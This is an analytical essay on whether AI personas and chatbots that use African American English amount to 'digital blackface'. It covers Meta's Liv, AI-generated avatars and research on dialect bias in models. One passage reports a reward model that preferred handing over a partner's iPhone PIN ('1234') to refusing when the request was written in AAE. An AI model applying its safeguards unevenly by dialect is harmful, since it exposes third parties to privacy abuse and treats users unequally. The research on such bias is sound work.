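**People outside the group control it and profit from it.** Attiah writes that non-Black influencers put on Black accents and mannerisms to seem "cool", and that technology companies now do the same "to boost user engagement", while Black creators remain underpaid. A University of Edinburgh course blog quotes the writer Kemi-Olivia Alemoru on the animated rapper FN Meka. She defines digital blackface as "benefiting from a proximity to Blackness in the digital age" without having to be Black. The benefit may be money or only status. The same blog quotes Mia Moody, who has written about blackface in memes, on the "nerdy white guy" who finds that people respect him once he uses an avatar of a Black man with dreadlocks.

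Jackson developed this side of the argument in her 2019 book *White Negroes*. She accepts that cultures always borrow from one another and that nobody could stop them. She objects that when powerful people borrow from people with less power, the borrowers tend to get the money and the credit, which makes an existing inequality worse. On that view, who gets the money and credit for a chatbot matters morally as much as what the chatbot says. The premise that the borrowers profit describes what Meta was trying to do with Liv better than what it achieved, since a character that hardly anyone used can't have earned much. The premise is also weak against the FYI.AI radio persona, because the company belongs to will.i.am, who is Black.

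**It relies on stock traits.** Liv's biography led Attiah to expect exaggerated "sass", or "whatever Meta presumes Black women sound like". On NPR she compared Liv's account of Black family life, which included fried chicken and tributes to Martin Luther King and Maya Angelou, to a Hallmark card. Jackson had made a related point in *Teen Vogue* about reaction GIFs. She noticed that people who are not Black reach for clips of Black people to show extreme emotion, and she connected the habit with an old belief that Black people are naturally excessive. Black people online, she wrote, become "your sass, your nonchalance, your fury". The distortion comes from which moments people choose and how often they repeat them, even if nobody in the clips is acting falsely.

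Jackson's point about selection fits Liv better than the word "inaccurate" does. Many Black families cook collard greens and celebrate Juneteenth, and anyone asked how they celebrate their heritage is likely to mention food and holidays. When Attiah also asked about the White side of the family, Liv mentioned corned beef and cabbage on St. Patrick's Day and Polish pierogies at Easter, so the model apparently reduced every ethnicity to food. A critic can reply that the results are not equal, because Americans see White characters of every kind and have no long tradition of jokes about pierogies like the one about fried chicken. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People made roughly this complaint about *Amos 'n' Andy* on television.

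The published conversation gives little support for a charge about dialect. Liv's messages contain "spill the tea", chummy warmth and many exclamation marks, but not the habitual "be", dropped copula, negative concord or perfective "done" of African American English. Attiah objected to Liv's manner and to slang that did not suit the occasion.

**It can take the place of Black speakers.** In the NPR interview, host Ayesha Rascoe asked Attiah whether she would want AI personas to be diverse if companies were going to make them anyway. "I would prefer humans," she said. She also doubted that hiring more Black creators to make "better Black bots" was the answer. So she would still have considered a more accurate Liv with a Black design team a mistake, although the chatbot's own replies had proposed one.

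Critics worry about lost work and about who speaks for Black people. Liv wrote that a rebuilt version of itself could support the "queer Black community". Attiah found this dark because, she wrote, the company behind it had actively suppressed discussion of Black and queer issues on its platforms. She also worried about people who might use such a character as a friend. Someone struggling with being Black or queer could become attached to the character and then read that it ought not to exist. This danger is specific to conversation, since GIFs and radio comedies can't reply to a lonely person. It is conjecture, though, because Attiah did not cite anyone to whom it had happened.

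Replacement is the hardest objection to address. Better writing would address stock traits, and ownership or fair pay would address much of the complaint about profit. But if the problem is that a chatbot takes a place a Black person could have, improving the chatbot may make the problem worse, because a convincing imitation is a better substitute than a clumsy one. Critics who mock a chatbot's slang as fake and also fear that it will replace Black speakers are therefore making two separate complaints, and a developer who fixed the slang would not resolve the second.

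### An assistant that only uses slang

Most chatbots are not given a race, children or a home town. If an ordinary assistant tells a user that her essay "slays" or asks her to "spill the tea" about a bad date, the premise about identity mostly fails, because the assistant has not presented itself as a Black person and will say that it is a computer program if she asks. A listener might still hear a Black persona if the assistant used enough slang, or used it in a voice that sounded Black, and there is no clear point at which borrowed vocabulary becomes a character.

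The premise about control and profit fully applies, because the company neither pays nor credits the Black and queer speakers who made the words popular. But the same is true of most advertising and much ordinary conversation, so this premise alone supports a complaint about appropriation in general, not about blackface.

Whether the assistant relies on stock traits depends on when it uses the slang. A single "slay" is not a stereotype, but an assistant that used Black slang for jokes and gossip and Standard American English for tax or medicine would repeat the pattern in films that keep AAE for comic parts. A reader could not see this in a single reply, but a tester could find it by sorting several thousand replies by topic. As for replacement, the assistant takes no role that a Black performer would otherwise have had.

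Attiah's complaint about the chameleon does apply to assistants with no persona. She had never told Liv that she was Black, and she resented being told that it had inferred from her tone that she was not a "neutral" user. An assistant that added slang for users who sounded Black could offend in the same way, even if it used the slang correctly.

### Faces and voices

Since Liv, critics have applied the charge more and more to generated video, where appearance matters more than grammar, though speech still plays a part in some cases. Defender Network (2025) describes "Bigfoot Baddie", a trend of AI-generated videos showing gorillas made up as sexualised Black women, with blonde wigs, long nails and exaggerated slang. Pages that posted them gained hundreds of thousands of followers. AIChief, summarising an investigation by *The Verge*, reports dozens of TikTok accounts whose invented sellers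 promote goods such as crochet bags and belt buckles, and whose automated replies to comments sometimes attempt AAE. Critics have also applied the charge to portrayals of people other than Black Americans. Guenzler (2026) reports in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* that critics used it against "Jarren", an AI-generated Aboriginal presenter of wildlife videos whose owner is a South African man living in New Zealand.

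In March 2026, the BBC and Riddance, a group that works on detecting AI video, published an investigation of the largest case, a set of sexualised accounts depicting AI-generated Black women. About 60 of the accounts linked to sites selling explicit material, according to Atlanta Black Star's *Investigation Exposes AI Scammers Hijacking Real Women's Bodies And Creating Black 'Caricatures'* (2026). Their names included words like "ebony" and "noir", and some had captions such as "loves white men". Angel Nulani, one of the researchers, said that "their existence perpetuates a long history of the exploitation of black people".

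Some of the accounts used real women's work. AfroTech reports that an altered version of a video by the model Riya Ulan drew 35 million views on TikTok and 173 million on Instagram, far more than her original. A later investigation by *Glamour UK* found others, including "Nia Noir", an invented woman with a million followers. In Black Enterprise's *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women*, Josephine, a 21-year-old creator in Sierra Leone, describes finding an AI figure that copied one of her dances move for move. She calls it a "sloppy caricature" made to attract viewers.

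These accounts fit the critics' premises more closely than Liv did. Their operators presented invented people as Black women, often without an AI label, and made money doing so with crude sexual stereotypes. The accounts also competed with the women whose videos they copied, so they support the premise about replacement better than Liv did. Tati Kapaya, who founded a group for content creators, told *Glamour UK* that "Black women are paid less. We get less exposure", and that the fakes were adding to the problem.

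TikTok banned about 20 accounts after the BBC's inquiries, and Meta began an investigation, according to the OECD's *TikTok and Instagram Ban Accounts for Unlabeled, Exploitative AI-Generated Black Female Avatars* (2026). Meta later told *Glamour UK* that it had removed whichever of the magazine's examples broke its rules. TikTok said it prohibits AI content that uses people without their permission and content that promotes sexual services. An operator who invented a Black woman from scratch, labelled her as AI and sold nothing explicit would apparently have broken neither rule. As with Liv, the company removed the accounts without having to decide whether the critics were right about race.

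Emma, the avatar that the Seattle company Nuance Labs released on November 9, 2026, is a more difficult case for the critics. It holds live video conversations and reacts with its face while the user is still talking. In *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), the company says that the face and voice come from a real actress, who worked with its staff to capture how she listens and speaks. It designed the mannerisms to be those of "a specific character" rather than "an average or generalization of training data". This is a direct attempt to avoid caricature, although the company wrote the description for the launch, before the criticism began.

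The actress, Courtney Goffney, is Black. She won the part at an audition and licensed her likeness. "I'm so happy to be the one Emma is based off of", she says in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* (Skinner, 2026). *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* (Courquet-Lesaulnier, 2026) still calls Emma "a bit of digital Blackface" and compares it to the mammy, a Black woman who soothes everyone and lets them say what they like to her. Nuance Labs says that Emma will disagree with users, and Goffney likes the way it pushes back when they are rude. This only partly answers the comparison, because the mammy of film and radio also scolded people.

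According to Courquet-Lesaulnier, Goffney says she asked the company to restrict what Emma says about race, politics and religion, to keep the character distinct from herself. She explained that Emma is "clearly Black" but won't discuss it with users. The restriction prevents Emma from making speeches about its heritage, as Liv did. It also means that Emma looks and sounds Black but can't discuss being Black, which a critic could take as further evidence that the company wanted only the appearance.

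Jalloh (2026), in *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, accepts that the actress consented and was paid, and asks instead who was present when the company decided to use a Black woman's face. Nuance Labs says it considered more than 200 performers. It has three founders, all former Apple researchers, and had raised $50 million, as Schlosser (2026) reported that September in *Seattle's Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*. None of this establishes who made the choice or why. Jalloh wrote a week after the launch that the company had not answered. *Newsweek* asked the company for comment at the start of December, and its article reports no reply.

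Jalloh also points out that a licence records what the actress agreed to when she signed, and cannot show what the face will say or sell in two years, or who will own it. An actor given a bad line can at least argue about it, as Spencer Williams did with Freeman Gosden over the dialect in the television version of *Amos 'n' Andy*. Emma and a second avatar, Nora, held more than a million conversations in their first two weeks, and Goffney had no chance to object to any of Emma's lines before users heard them.

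## The case that a chatbot speaking the user's dialect is inclusive

Liv and Emma are characters that companies presented as Black. An ordinary assistant has no race or life story, but it still has to answer in some variety of English, and it nearly always uses Standard American English. The case for dialect-speaking chatbots starts from the fact that Standard American English is itself a dialect, so a company whose chatbot always uses it has chosen a dialect, even if nobody there thinks of it that way. Users who speak another dialect then have to adjust. A woman who texts her sister in African American English can ask a chatbot for a recipe the same way and get a stiff, formal reply, or she can switch to Standard American English before she asks.

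On this view, a chatbot that replied to speakers of African American English in their own dialect would only be doing for them what it already does for people who grew up speaking standard English. It wouldn't need a Black name, face or family history.

### How people adjust to one another

The argument relies on accommodation, the habit of shifting one's speech towards the other person's. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and others developed. Speakers can converge on the other person's way of talking, usually to win approval, diverge from it to mark a difference, or maintain their own.

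Suppose a caller to a bank relaxes into African American English and the clerk stays formal. People so routinely shift their speech towards each other's, mostly without noticing, that the caller may hear the formality as coldness. She may be wrong, since the clerk may have no other way of talking. Communication accommodation theory, which calls this shift convergence, doesn't imply that more of it is always better. People converge mainly towards the variety with higher status, and a White clerk who began dropping "is" for a Black caller would probably give more offence than one who stayed formal.

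Chatbots already adapt to their users' language in other ways. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied English conversations from a large collection of real ChatGPT transcripts, recorded when it ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The study measured how much more often replies contained a given kind of word when the previous message had contained it, compared with replies overall. ChatGPT's use of negative words such as "not" rose by 21 percentage points when the user had just used one, while users' own rose by 8 points when ChatGPT had. For common nouns the figures were 44 and 14, compared with 10 to 13 in conversations between people. Some of the noun figure must come from the topic, because an answer about a broken printer has to mention the printer. But topic doesn't easily explain the rise in negatives, which suggests that chatbots do accommodate their users to some extent.

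### What happens when the user writes in AAE

Kou and colleagues had native speakers put 287 requests into Standard American English and six other varieties without changing the content. One AAE request mentions "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", where the standard version has "keeps". The researchers scored how much the replies to the two versions differed in dialect, ignoring phrases copied from the request. A score of 0 means no difference, and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did.

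For AAE, none of the five deployed chatbots tested scored above 0.009. For British spelling, the scores ran from 0.089 to 0.207, so a user who wrote "colour" had some chance of getting British spelling back. The two measures differ somewhat, and matching a user's spelling is a much smaller step than matching their grammar. The gap between AAE and Nigerian Pidgin is harder to explain. Pidgin has low prestige and a grammar further from standard English than AAE's, yet the same chatbots scored between 0.116 and 0.502 on it. Chatbots normally answer people in the language they write in, and perhaps they treat Pidgin more like a separate language.

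When Kou and colleagues told the open model OLMo-2-7B to reply in the user's variety, it used features of African American English (AAE) at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with about 1% without the instruction. Inability therefore doesn't explain why the model used so little AAE by default.

De Timmerman and colleagues tested models on conversation instead of requests. They used the same 100 five-turn excerpts of recorded talk from CORAAL in which their linguist had counted dialect features, and withheld the next turn. Another model summarised the withheld turn in one line, and the researchers checked and corrected the summary. The tested models then had to write the turn as the speaker would naturally say it. The instructions described the task as continuing a transcript and never mentioned dialect.

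Each of the three set-ups generated 50 versions of every missing turn, for 15,000 in all. A separate program, trained on CORAAL, searched them for the five features the linguist had counted, including a missing "-s" on verbs ("he come") and "is" or "was" with a plural subject ("they was").

| Who wrote the turn | Turns with at least one AAE feature | Conversations, out of 100, where any version had one |
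|---|---|---|
| The human speakers | 14% | 14 (one version each) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.5% | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 7.1% | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 5.0% | 37 |

The models used AAE at most about half as often as the people did, and they used it unevenly. In a typical conversation where a model used any AAE, it did so in only two to four of its 50 versions, but in a handful of conversations it did so in 46 to 49. Something in those conversations evidently cued the dialect strongly.

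The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figure is based on 100 turns. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 8% to 22%, the low end of which is close to GPT-4.1 mini's 7.5%. The one-line summaries were written in standard English, which may also have nudged the models towards it. A single linguist, who was not an AAE speaker, judged which continuations were more plausible in 200 blind comparisons. The linguist usually chose GPT-4.1 mini's, but that model wrote the longest turns, and the longer turn won 72% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The study therefore doesn't show whether AAE speakers would have found the turns with more dialect more natural.

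Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, used written AAE and a much larger sample. They had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,479 tweets into Standard American English, then split both versions of each tweet into an opening and a continuation. Given the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

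All six open models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, gave standard continuations a higher probability than AAE ones, even after an AAE opening. The preference was strongest for sentences with features such as negative concord. When the researchers instead asked the models to pick the better continuation after an AAE opening, Phi-4 picked the standard one 60% of the time, Gemma 3 picked the AAE one 63% of the time, and a DeepSeek-R1 model split its choices evenly.

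Part of this preference probably has nothing to do with dialect. One tweet reads "When Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp", and a model would assign a higher probability to its tidy translation no matter who wrote it. The multiple-choice results also depended on where the researchers cut the sentences. When they cut at the midpoint, Phi-4 picked the AAE continuation 60% of the time instead of 40%. Wu and colleagues attribute the change to words lost or repeated at the join, and rely more on the probabilities, which barely changed.

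### How training favours the standard

Post-training often uses a reward model, a program that scores possible replies so the chatbot can learn to produce high-scoring ones. It learns from replies that people, or sometimes other programs, have ranked. If a reward model marks down AAE, the chatbot will learn to avoid it, even though no one at the company wrote a rule against it.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and then on the same material translated into African American English (AAE). All 17 picked the better reply less often in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average. When the prompt was in AAE, they also scored replies in standard English higher than replies in AAE. The gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations, where 0.5 usually counts as a medium effect. A chatbot trained on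 those scores would learn to answer an AAE speaker in standard English.

The translations are a weak point. They came from a set of rules, some of which respell words to show pronunciation, and one reply invites the user to "uploat" some test results. Few AAE speakers would type that, and a reward model could reasonably score it low. On 2,365 pairs of texts with AAE written by real people, mostly on Twitter, six reward models scored the standard version higher and nine scored the AAE version higher. These texts had no prompts and didn't resemble chatbot replies, so this result isn't conclusive either. There is good evidence that these reward models give artificial AAE lower scores, but the evidence is much weaker for AAE as people write it.

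Reward models can't be the whole cause. Kou and colleagues followed open models through each stage of training and found that OLMo-2-7B hardly matched AAE even before post-training, scoring 0.022 against 0.171 for British spelling. The first stage of training had therefore already produced most of the difference between the two varieties. Post-training then cut the British score to about 0.06 and the AAE score to nearly zero.

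The researchers also examined what preference training rewarded, separately from what the finished models wrote. In all ten series of open models, after adjusting for how likely each reply already was, they found that preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singapore English. They devised this comparison after the study had begun. Their originally planned analysis showed the same tendency in nine of the ten series, but clearly in only two.

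### "It wasn't built for us"

These experiments measure text and can't show how anyone feels about it. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans for *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) about writing tools such as autocorrect, Grammarly and ChatGPT, and watched them work. Each participant spent three minutes writing a piece of gossip in Google Docs as if texting a best friend. A researcher then had ChatGPT continue the story, telling it to keep the writer's "tone and vernacular consistent".

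Most of the complaints were about being corrected. A portfolio manager in Denver expected a program to change "fleek" to "flake" and concluded that such tools didn't capture Black expressions "because it wasn't built for us". Several participants described red lines under their own names or those of other Black people. A graduate student in Virginia said that corrections in her private messages forced her to "uncode" switch, meaning to give up her own way of talking where she had no reason to. An undergraduate in Georgia said that "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong".

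The participants also valued standard English for some purposes. They used the tools to make work emails sound professional, and one thought the tools could help job applicants get past automated screening. The Denver participant said that with Grammarly "you sound like an American person, or like a Caucasian person", but added that she didn't equate the two herself.

They disagreed about whether the software should use African American English (AAE). One man said that communicating in it would make the tools "more inclusive for a broader range of users", and another wanted them to imitate African American conversation more. A graduate student in informatics found ChatGPT's continuation of her story "almost disrespectful" and compared its slang to films from the 1970s. But she also said that an AI should understand AAE speakers and perhaps answer them in AAE, as long as it avoided stereotypes.

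Basoah and colleagues interviewed 13 people, recruited through the lead researcher's networks. All but one were under 35, and most had degrees. A sample this small and selective can't show how common their experiences are, but the interviews are good evidence of the kinds of problems that occur. Most of those problems were not a failure to reply in AAE.

### Understanding, accepting and speaking

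The case for inclusion often combines three separate abilities: understanding a dialect, accepting it and speaking it. If a user writes, "My brother be working nights, so when he gonna see his kids?", a chatbot that understands the dialect treats the night work as a regular schedule and suggests mornings or weekends. One that accepts the dialect doesn't rewrite "be working" unless the user asks for standard English. One that speaks it answers with something like "If he be working nights, he can take them to school."

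A chatbot can have one of these abilities without the others. Of De Timmerman and colleagues' three set-ups, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best at recognising AAE but produced the least of it. With its better set of instructions, it found 98% of the AAE features, averaged across the five kinds, and 85% of the features it reported were real. The jive filter of 1986, by contrast, produced imitation dialect without understanding any language.

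A model that misunderstands a user's dialect can do practical harm. In an example from Mire and colleagues, a reward model scored a refusal higher when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN and the exchange was in standard English, but scored the reply "1234" higher when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Wu and colleagues asked six models whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral. Even after filtering out unstable translations, they found that the answer changed with the dialect for 13% of tweets on the best model and 48% on the worst. A company that used such a model to sort complaints would misread some of them because of the customers' grammar. A model that reads AAE properly would fix this, and it could report its results in any dialect.

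A program that autocorrects or underlines AAE fails to accept the user's dialect, but it can fix this by leaving the user's words alone, without imitating anyone. This also weakens the claim that a standard-English chatbot leaves AAE speakers to do the code-switching. If the chatbot understood AAE fully and never corrected it, they could write however they liked and would only have to read standard English, as nearly all of them do every day. In Giles's terms, the chatbot would be maintaining its own variety, much as a pharmacist from Ohio does with a customer from Atlanta, and few customers would feel more included if the pharmacist started using habitual "be".

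Defenders of chatbots that speak African American English (AAE) would need evidence that people benefit when a chatbot uses the dialect with them. Evidence that chatbots misread and correct AAE doesn't show that they need to speak it, and evidence that they don't speak it shows even less, because it only describes the behaviour in dispute. But Mire and colleagues cite one study in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot as less trustworthy than a standard one.

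Writing on the user's behalf is an important exception. When someone asks for the next lines of her own story, accepting her dialect means producing it, because the words will appear as hers. A continuation in standard English would replace her voice with someone else's, which a standard-English answer to a question does not do. One participant in Basoah's study asked ChatGPT for a conversation between himself and another person, and got "Hey, dude, how are you doing?" He corrected it several times without success. The studies by De Timmerman et al. and Wu et al. both tested continuations, so their results support calls for better writing tools more directly than calls for chatbots that talk to people in AAE.

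Tools that write in a user's dialect seem feasible. Wu and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on African American English (AAE) text with its activity on standard text, then added part of the difference to the model's activity while it wrote. Three AAE speakers, who belonged to the research team but didn't know which version was which, compared adjusted and ordinary continuations of 200 tweets. They found the adjusted one a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of judgments and the ordinary one in 10%. They called the adjusted continuations exaggerated 5% of the time and the ordinary ones 35%. So a model can use more dialect without producing more caricature, at least when it has a real person's sentence to follow.

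### The defenders' answer

A defender can accept all of this and still object to the comparison with the pharmacist, who talks the same way to everyone. Chatbots already adapt to users who write in British spelling, Nigerian Pidgin or French, and nobody accuses a chatbot that answers in French of pretending to be French. If AAE is a full variety of English, as linguists say, leaving it out looks like a judgment on its worth. A critic can reply that someone who writes in French may not be able to read an answer in standard English, whereas an AAE speaker almost certainly can. AAE replies are therefore seldom necessary for comprehension, but the complaint about unequal respect remains. A company could meet that complaint equally well by matching nobody's variety of English.

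Defenders can also argue that it isn't enough for a chatbot to accept dialect without speaking it. One participant in Basoah's study worried that children who use AI "might think this is the only way that you're supposed to speak". A chatbot that never corrected "ain't" could still teach them that if it gave all its explanations of science and law in standard English. Blevins found that people converge on ChatGPT about as much as they do on one another, so AAE speakers who use chatbots a lot might drift towards standard English without noticing, which would be a harm even if the chatbots accepted their dialect. But that study measured common words, not dialect grammar, and nobody has shown such a drift.

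The remaining difficulty is how a chatbot would know when to use AAE. Karen Attiah resented Liv's claim to have inferred an identity from her tone. A chatbot could avoid guessing anyone's race by matching only the grammar the user writes in, and Kou and colleagues tried to train a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to do this. When they added examples that rewarded dialect replies, they saw no effect until the examples made up a third of the training pairs, and then the model also began using dialect features with people who had written in standard English. They next penalised replies that had too little dialect, too much, or any at all for a standard-English user. The model matched AAE speakers more closely, even on features it hadn't been trained to use, with no detectable increase in dialect for anyone else. The researchers leave it to the people who speak the dialect to decide whether to use such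 a method.

Companies could instead offer a dialect setting and let each user decide. De Timmerman and colleagues oppose making people ask, because the people the software already serves worst would then have to work to get equal treatment. The labels would also be awkward. The informatics student in Basoah's study proposed a "writer's mode" alongside an "academic mode", then withdrew the idea because the academic mode would still mean standard English.

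## The case that borrowing a dialect harms no one

Someone who sees no need for a chatbot to speak AAE may still think the imitation is harmless. Supporters of this view have less to prove than those who argue for inclusion, because they only have to show that the imitation leaves AAE speakers no worse off. They make four arguments: that nobody owns a dialect, that much Black slang now belongs to young people in general, that a program has no contempt to express, and that a user who asks for the style has agreed to it. The writers who developed the first two were mostly discussing musicians, poets and teenagers, and not all their points apply to software.

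### Nobody owns a dialect

The linguist John McWhorter, who is Black, has long defended this kind of borrowing. In *You Can’t ‘Steal’ a Culture* (2014), he said people should take it as a compliment. Why Evolution Is True's *McWhorter on “cultural language appropriation”* (2021) quotes a later column in which he asked whether any two groups had ever mixed closely and kept their speech apart, and said he knew of none. He also asked whether stopping the mixing now would be moral progress, and noted that hardly anyone wishes White musicians had never taken up jazz or rock and roll. He thinks White Americans talk more like Black Americans than they used to because the two groups are more at ease with each other.

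The novelist Ralph Ellison argued in 1970 that African American idiom was part of American speech from the beginning, according to RealClearPolicy's *Let Us Now Praise Cultural Appropriation* (2021). If so, there has never been a purely White American English.

In *The Lies That Bind* (2018), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that people who treat a style as a group's property are applying a modern commercial idea to traditions that did not have it. He also notes that weavers in Ghana first made kente cloth, now a symbol of African heritage, with silk thread from Asia. But he thinks people who allege appropriation are sometimes identifying a real offence, usually disrespect or exploitation. A critic of Liv could therefore drop the claim of theft and still object to the stock traits and the profit.

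McWhorter sets conditions too. In 2018 *The Nation* published "How-To", a poem in which a White poet, Anders Carlson-Wee, wrote as a homeless speaker of AAE. Burt and Giménez Smith (2018), in *Letters From the September 10-17, 2018, Issue*, quote the poet Nate Marshall's complaint that it felt like "trafficking inappropriately in Black language". Carlson-Wee apologised, and according to ArtsJournal's *There's Nothing Wrong With Black English* (2018) his apology mentioned blackface. McWhorter defended the poem but said, in a passage that Althouse (2018) quotes, that it would be time to "call foul" if such a poet handled the grammar gracelessly. He told Columbia Magazine that young people's use of AAE was "an indicator of acceptance", but that White people would have to treat the N-word as taboo, even in the form that Black men use to mean "buddy", because it would be so hard for Black people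 to hear.

The argument from history is weaker when the borrower is a program. McWhorter takes mixed speech as a sign that people have become comfortable together, but a chatbot can supply the words to someone who has never talked with an AAE speaker, in which case they aren't evidence of that comfort.

A group might also have a say over a style that it doesn't own. C. Thi Nguyen and Matthew Strohl, in *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups* (2019), start from the pet names that Nguyen and his wife have for each other. If the couple asked their friends not to use the names, the request alone would give the friends a reason to stop, even though nobody owns a pet name and a friend who used one would probably do no damage.

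Nguyen and Strohl think large groups can be intimate in a similar way. Members may never meet, but they share practices, such as hairstyles, music or ways of dressing, that give them a sense of belonging. When members ask outsiders to leave such a practice alone, the request itself is a reason to do so. That reason is stronger if the group has been oppressed, though other considerations can outweigh it. Nguyen and Strohl include slang among the styles people borrow.

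On this view, even a perfect imitation can be wrong. A friend who does the couple's dance with every step right is still doing what they asked him not to do. If AAE speakers agreed that they wanted chatbots not to use their dialect, a developer couldn't satisfy them by making the grammar more accurate.

But AAE speakers have not agreed on this, and they have no assembly that could decide for them. For such a group, Nguyen and Strohl would accept something close to agreement, where a considerable number of members say the same thing and hardly any object. Karen Attiah would rather have humans than better Black bots, while McWhorter welcomes borrowing by people. The Black Americans whom Basoah and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about whether software should use AAE. Nguyen and Strohl warn outsiders against settling such a disagreement by choosing a convenient default. A company would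 in effect overrule some speakers whether it refused all AAE until everyone approved, which would mean refusing forever, or used the dialect freely until everyone objected.

Other philosophers dispute the theory. Dodd (2021), in *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness*, agrees that people sometimes object to borrowing because they believe it breaches their group's intimacy, but thinks that even a settled belief of this kind can be mistaken. Carnegy-Arbuthnott rejects the appeal to intimacy and defends a theory of ownership, in which members of an oppressed group can have a claim to its style. On that theory too, disagreement within the group severely limits when anyone can press the claim, so critics of chatbots would not have a much easier case.

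### Slang that everyone uses

In May 2021 *Saturday Night Live* broadcast a sketch in which a doctor had to translate his news into "Gen Z slang" for a group of teenagers, using words such as "bestie", "salty" and "no cap" ("I'm not kidding"). Viewers complained that most of the slang was Black, and McWhorter wrote his column in response. Slate's *Sorry SNL, Gen Z Didn’t Invent That Slang* made the same complaint and added that the internet makes it easy for such words to lose their original context.

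That loss of context also supports a defence. A White sixteen-year-old who says "no cap" is not pretending to be Black, and she may not know where the phrase came from. Language models learned the phrase partly from people like her. If she isn't pretending, it is hard to see why an assistant with no race or life story would be.

Critics who hear every such phrase as an impersonation also risk stereotyping Black people. An essay on digital blackface at Aesthetics for Birds, a philosophy site, warns that accusing people who share memes of "pretending to be black" seems to imply that Black people behave in a certain way. The warning applies better to a critic who concludes that a chatbot is "acting Black" because its reply sounds sassy or enthusiastic than to one who objects to its use of dialect. Linguists have documented the grammar of AAE, and nobody needs a stereotype to know that many Black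 people speak it.

The defence that a chatbot is only using teenage slang works only for vocabulary. "No cap" has become ordinary teenage English, but habitual "be" (as in "she be working") has not, so the defence doesn't cover a chatbot that attempts the grammar. It also doesn't cover a character with a Black name and photograph, because the slang is then part of how the chatbot portrays a Black person.

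Defenders can argue that widely used slang such as "no cap" may no longer be intimate to Black speakers. A practice is intimate only while it helps to bind the group together, and a phrase that advertisers and other people's children use may no longer do that, even if its originators would have liked to keep it. Popularity alone is a weaker reason to doubt the group's claim, though Nguyen and Strohl's theory might seem to support it. They say that a couple whose private dance turns out to be the Electric Slide can't stop their friends from dancing it. But the Electric Slide was already popular when this imaginary couple took it up, whereas Black speakers used the slang first and others copied it. If popularity alone cancelled a group's claim, outsiders could defeat any such claim by ignoring it for long enough.

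The CNN writer John Blake would reject this defence. Black Enterprise's *Question of the Week* quotes his 2023 definition of digital blackface, which covers White people who co-opt Black "slang, catchphrases or culture" online for comic relief or to express emotion. By that definition, a large share of American teenagers engage in digital blackface every day, so it gives little help in deciding whether a chatbot's use of "no cap" is worse than anyone else's.

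### Whether an insult needs an insulter

An insult seems to require contempt, and few critics believe that a language model feels any. But a program that feels no contempt feels no admiration either, so defenders who excuse the chatbot because it feels nothing can't also argue, as McWhorter does, that imitation is a form of flattery.

The attitude could come from the people who design or use the program. A designer who instructs a character to be "loud, sassy and ghetto" has expressed a view of Black women, whatever goes on inside the model. A user who asks for a Black version of a colleague's resignation letter to make fun of him has also expressed an attitude. The model would then only convey that person's attitude, as a greeting card conveys its sender's.

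Imitating a dialect can be disrespectful even when nobody means any harm, as is often the case. Appiah imagines Kanye West making a music video that uses the Kaddish, the Jewish prayer for the dead, to mourn a wrecked Maserati. The video would insult Jews by trivialising something sacred, even if West had nothing against them and simply hadn't thought about it. A company can be thoughtless in the same way. If its testers notice that the assistant uses AAE only for jokes and it releases the product anyway, it has decided that the pattern isn't worth fixing, even if no one there feels contempt for Black people.

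A listener who associates African American English with criminals and clowns may hear an innocent sentence as comic. It would be unfair to accuse the speaker of an insult because of that reaction, but the sentence may still slightly strengthen the listener's stereotype. This suggests that it is better to ask whether the speech causes harm than whether it is insulting.

In his 2008 book *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts*, the philosopher James O. Young said he was "deeply skeptical" that artists seriously harm the cultures they borrow from. He accepted that Hollywood Westerns had probably increased discrimination against Native Americans, but he blamed the bigoted stereotypes and thought a film containing them would be just as wrong if a Native American had made it. Applied to chatbots, his argument implies that a demeaning character is wrong whoever builds it, and that an inoffensive one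 is not wrong merely because outsiders built it.

Matthes (2016), in *Cultural Appropriation Without Cultural Essentialism?*, thinks Young overlooked how the harm happens. Matthes uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of a credibility deficit, which occurs when prejudice leads people to believe a speaker less than they should. Stereotypes create such deficits, while members of dominant groups tend to be believed more than they should be. When they portray a marginalised group, even accurately, their audience may decide that its members have no special knowledge of their own lives.

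Suppose a student asks a chatbot what "he be working" means, and it wrongly tells her that he is at work now. A Black classmate says that it means he works regularly, but she believes the chatbot. Its error has made him less credible to her on a subject he knows well. Even if the chatbot had answered correctly, she might start consulting it instead of him. This second harm is less certain, because Matthes was writing about people whose social position makes others trust them. A chatbot would have to gain extra credibility another way, perhaps by sounding confident about everything, and experiments are needed to find out whether users trust it over AAE speakers.

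Pointing out that a chatbot feels no contempt answers only the accusation that the program itself is insulting people. Matthes cites the philosopher Sally Haslanger's point that oppression can exist without any particular person being the oppressor. Jackson's definition of digital blackface also doesn't depend on intent, and Fox News' *Diversity activists accuse Black DJ of wearing blackface* quotes Blake telling White readers that they may have done it "inadvertently".

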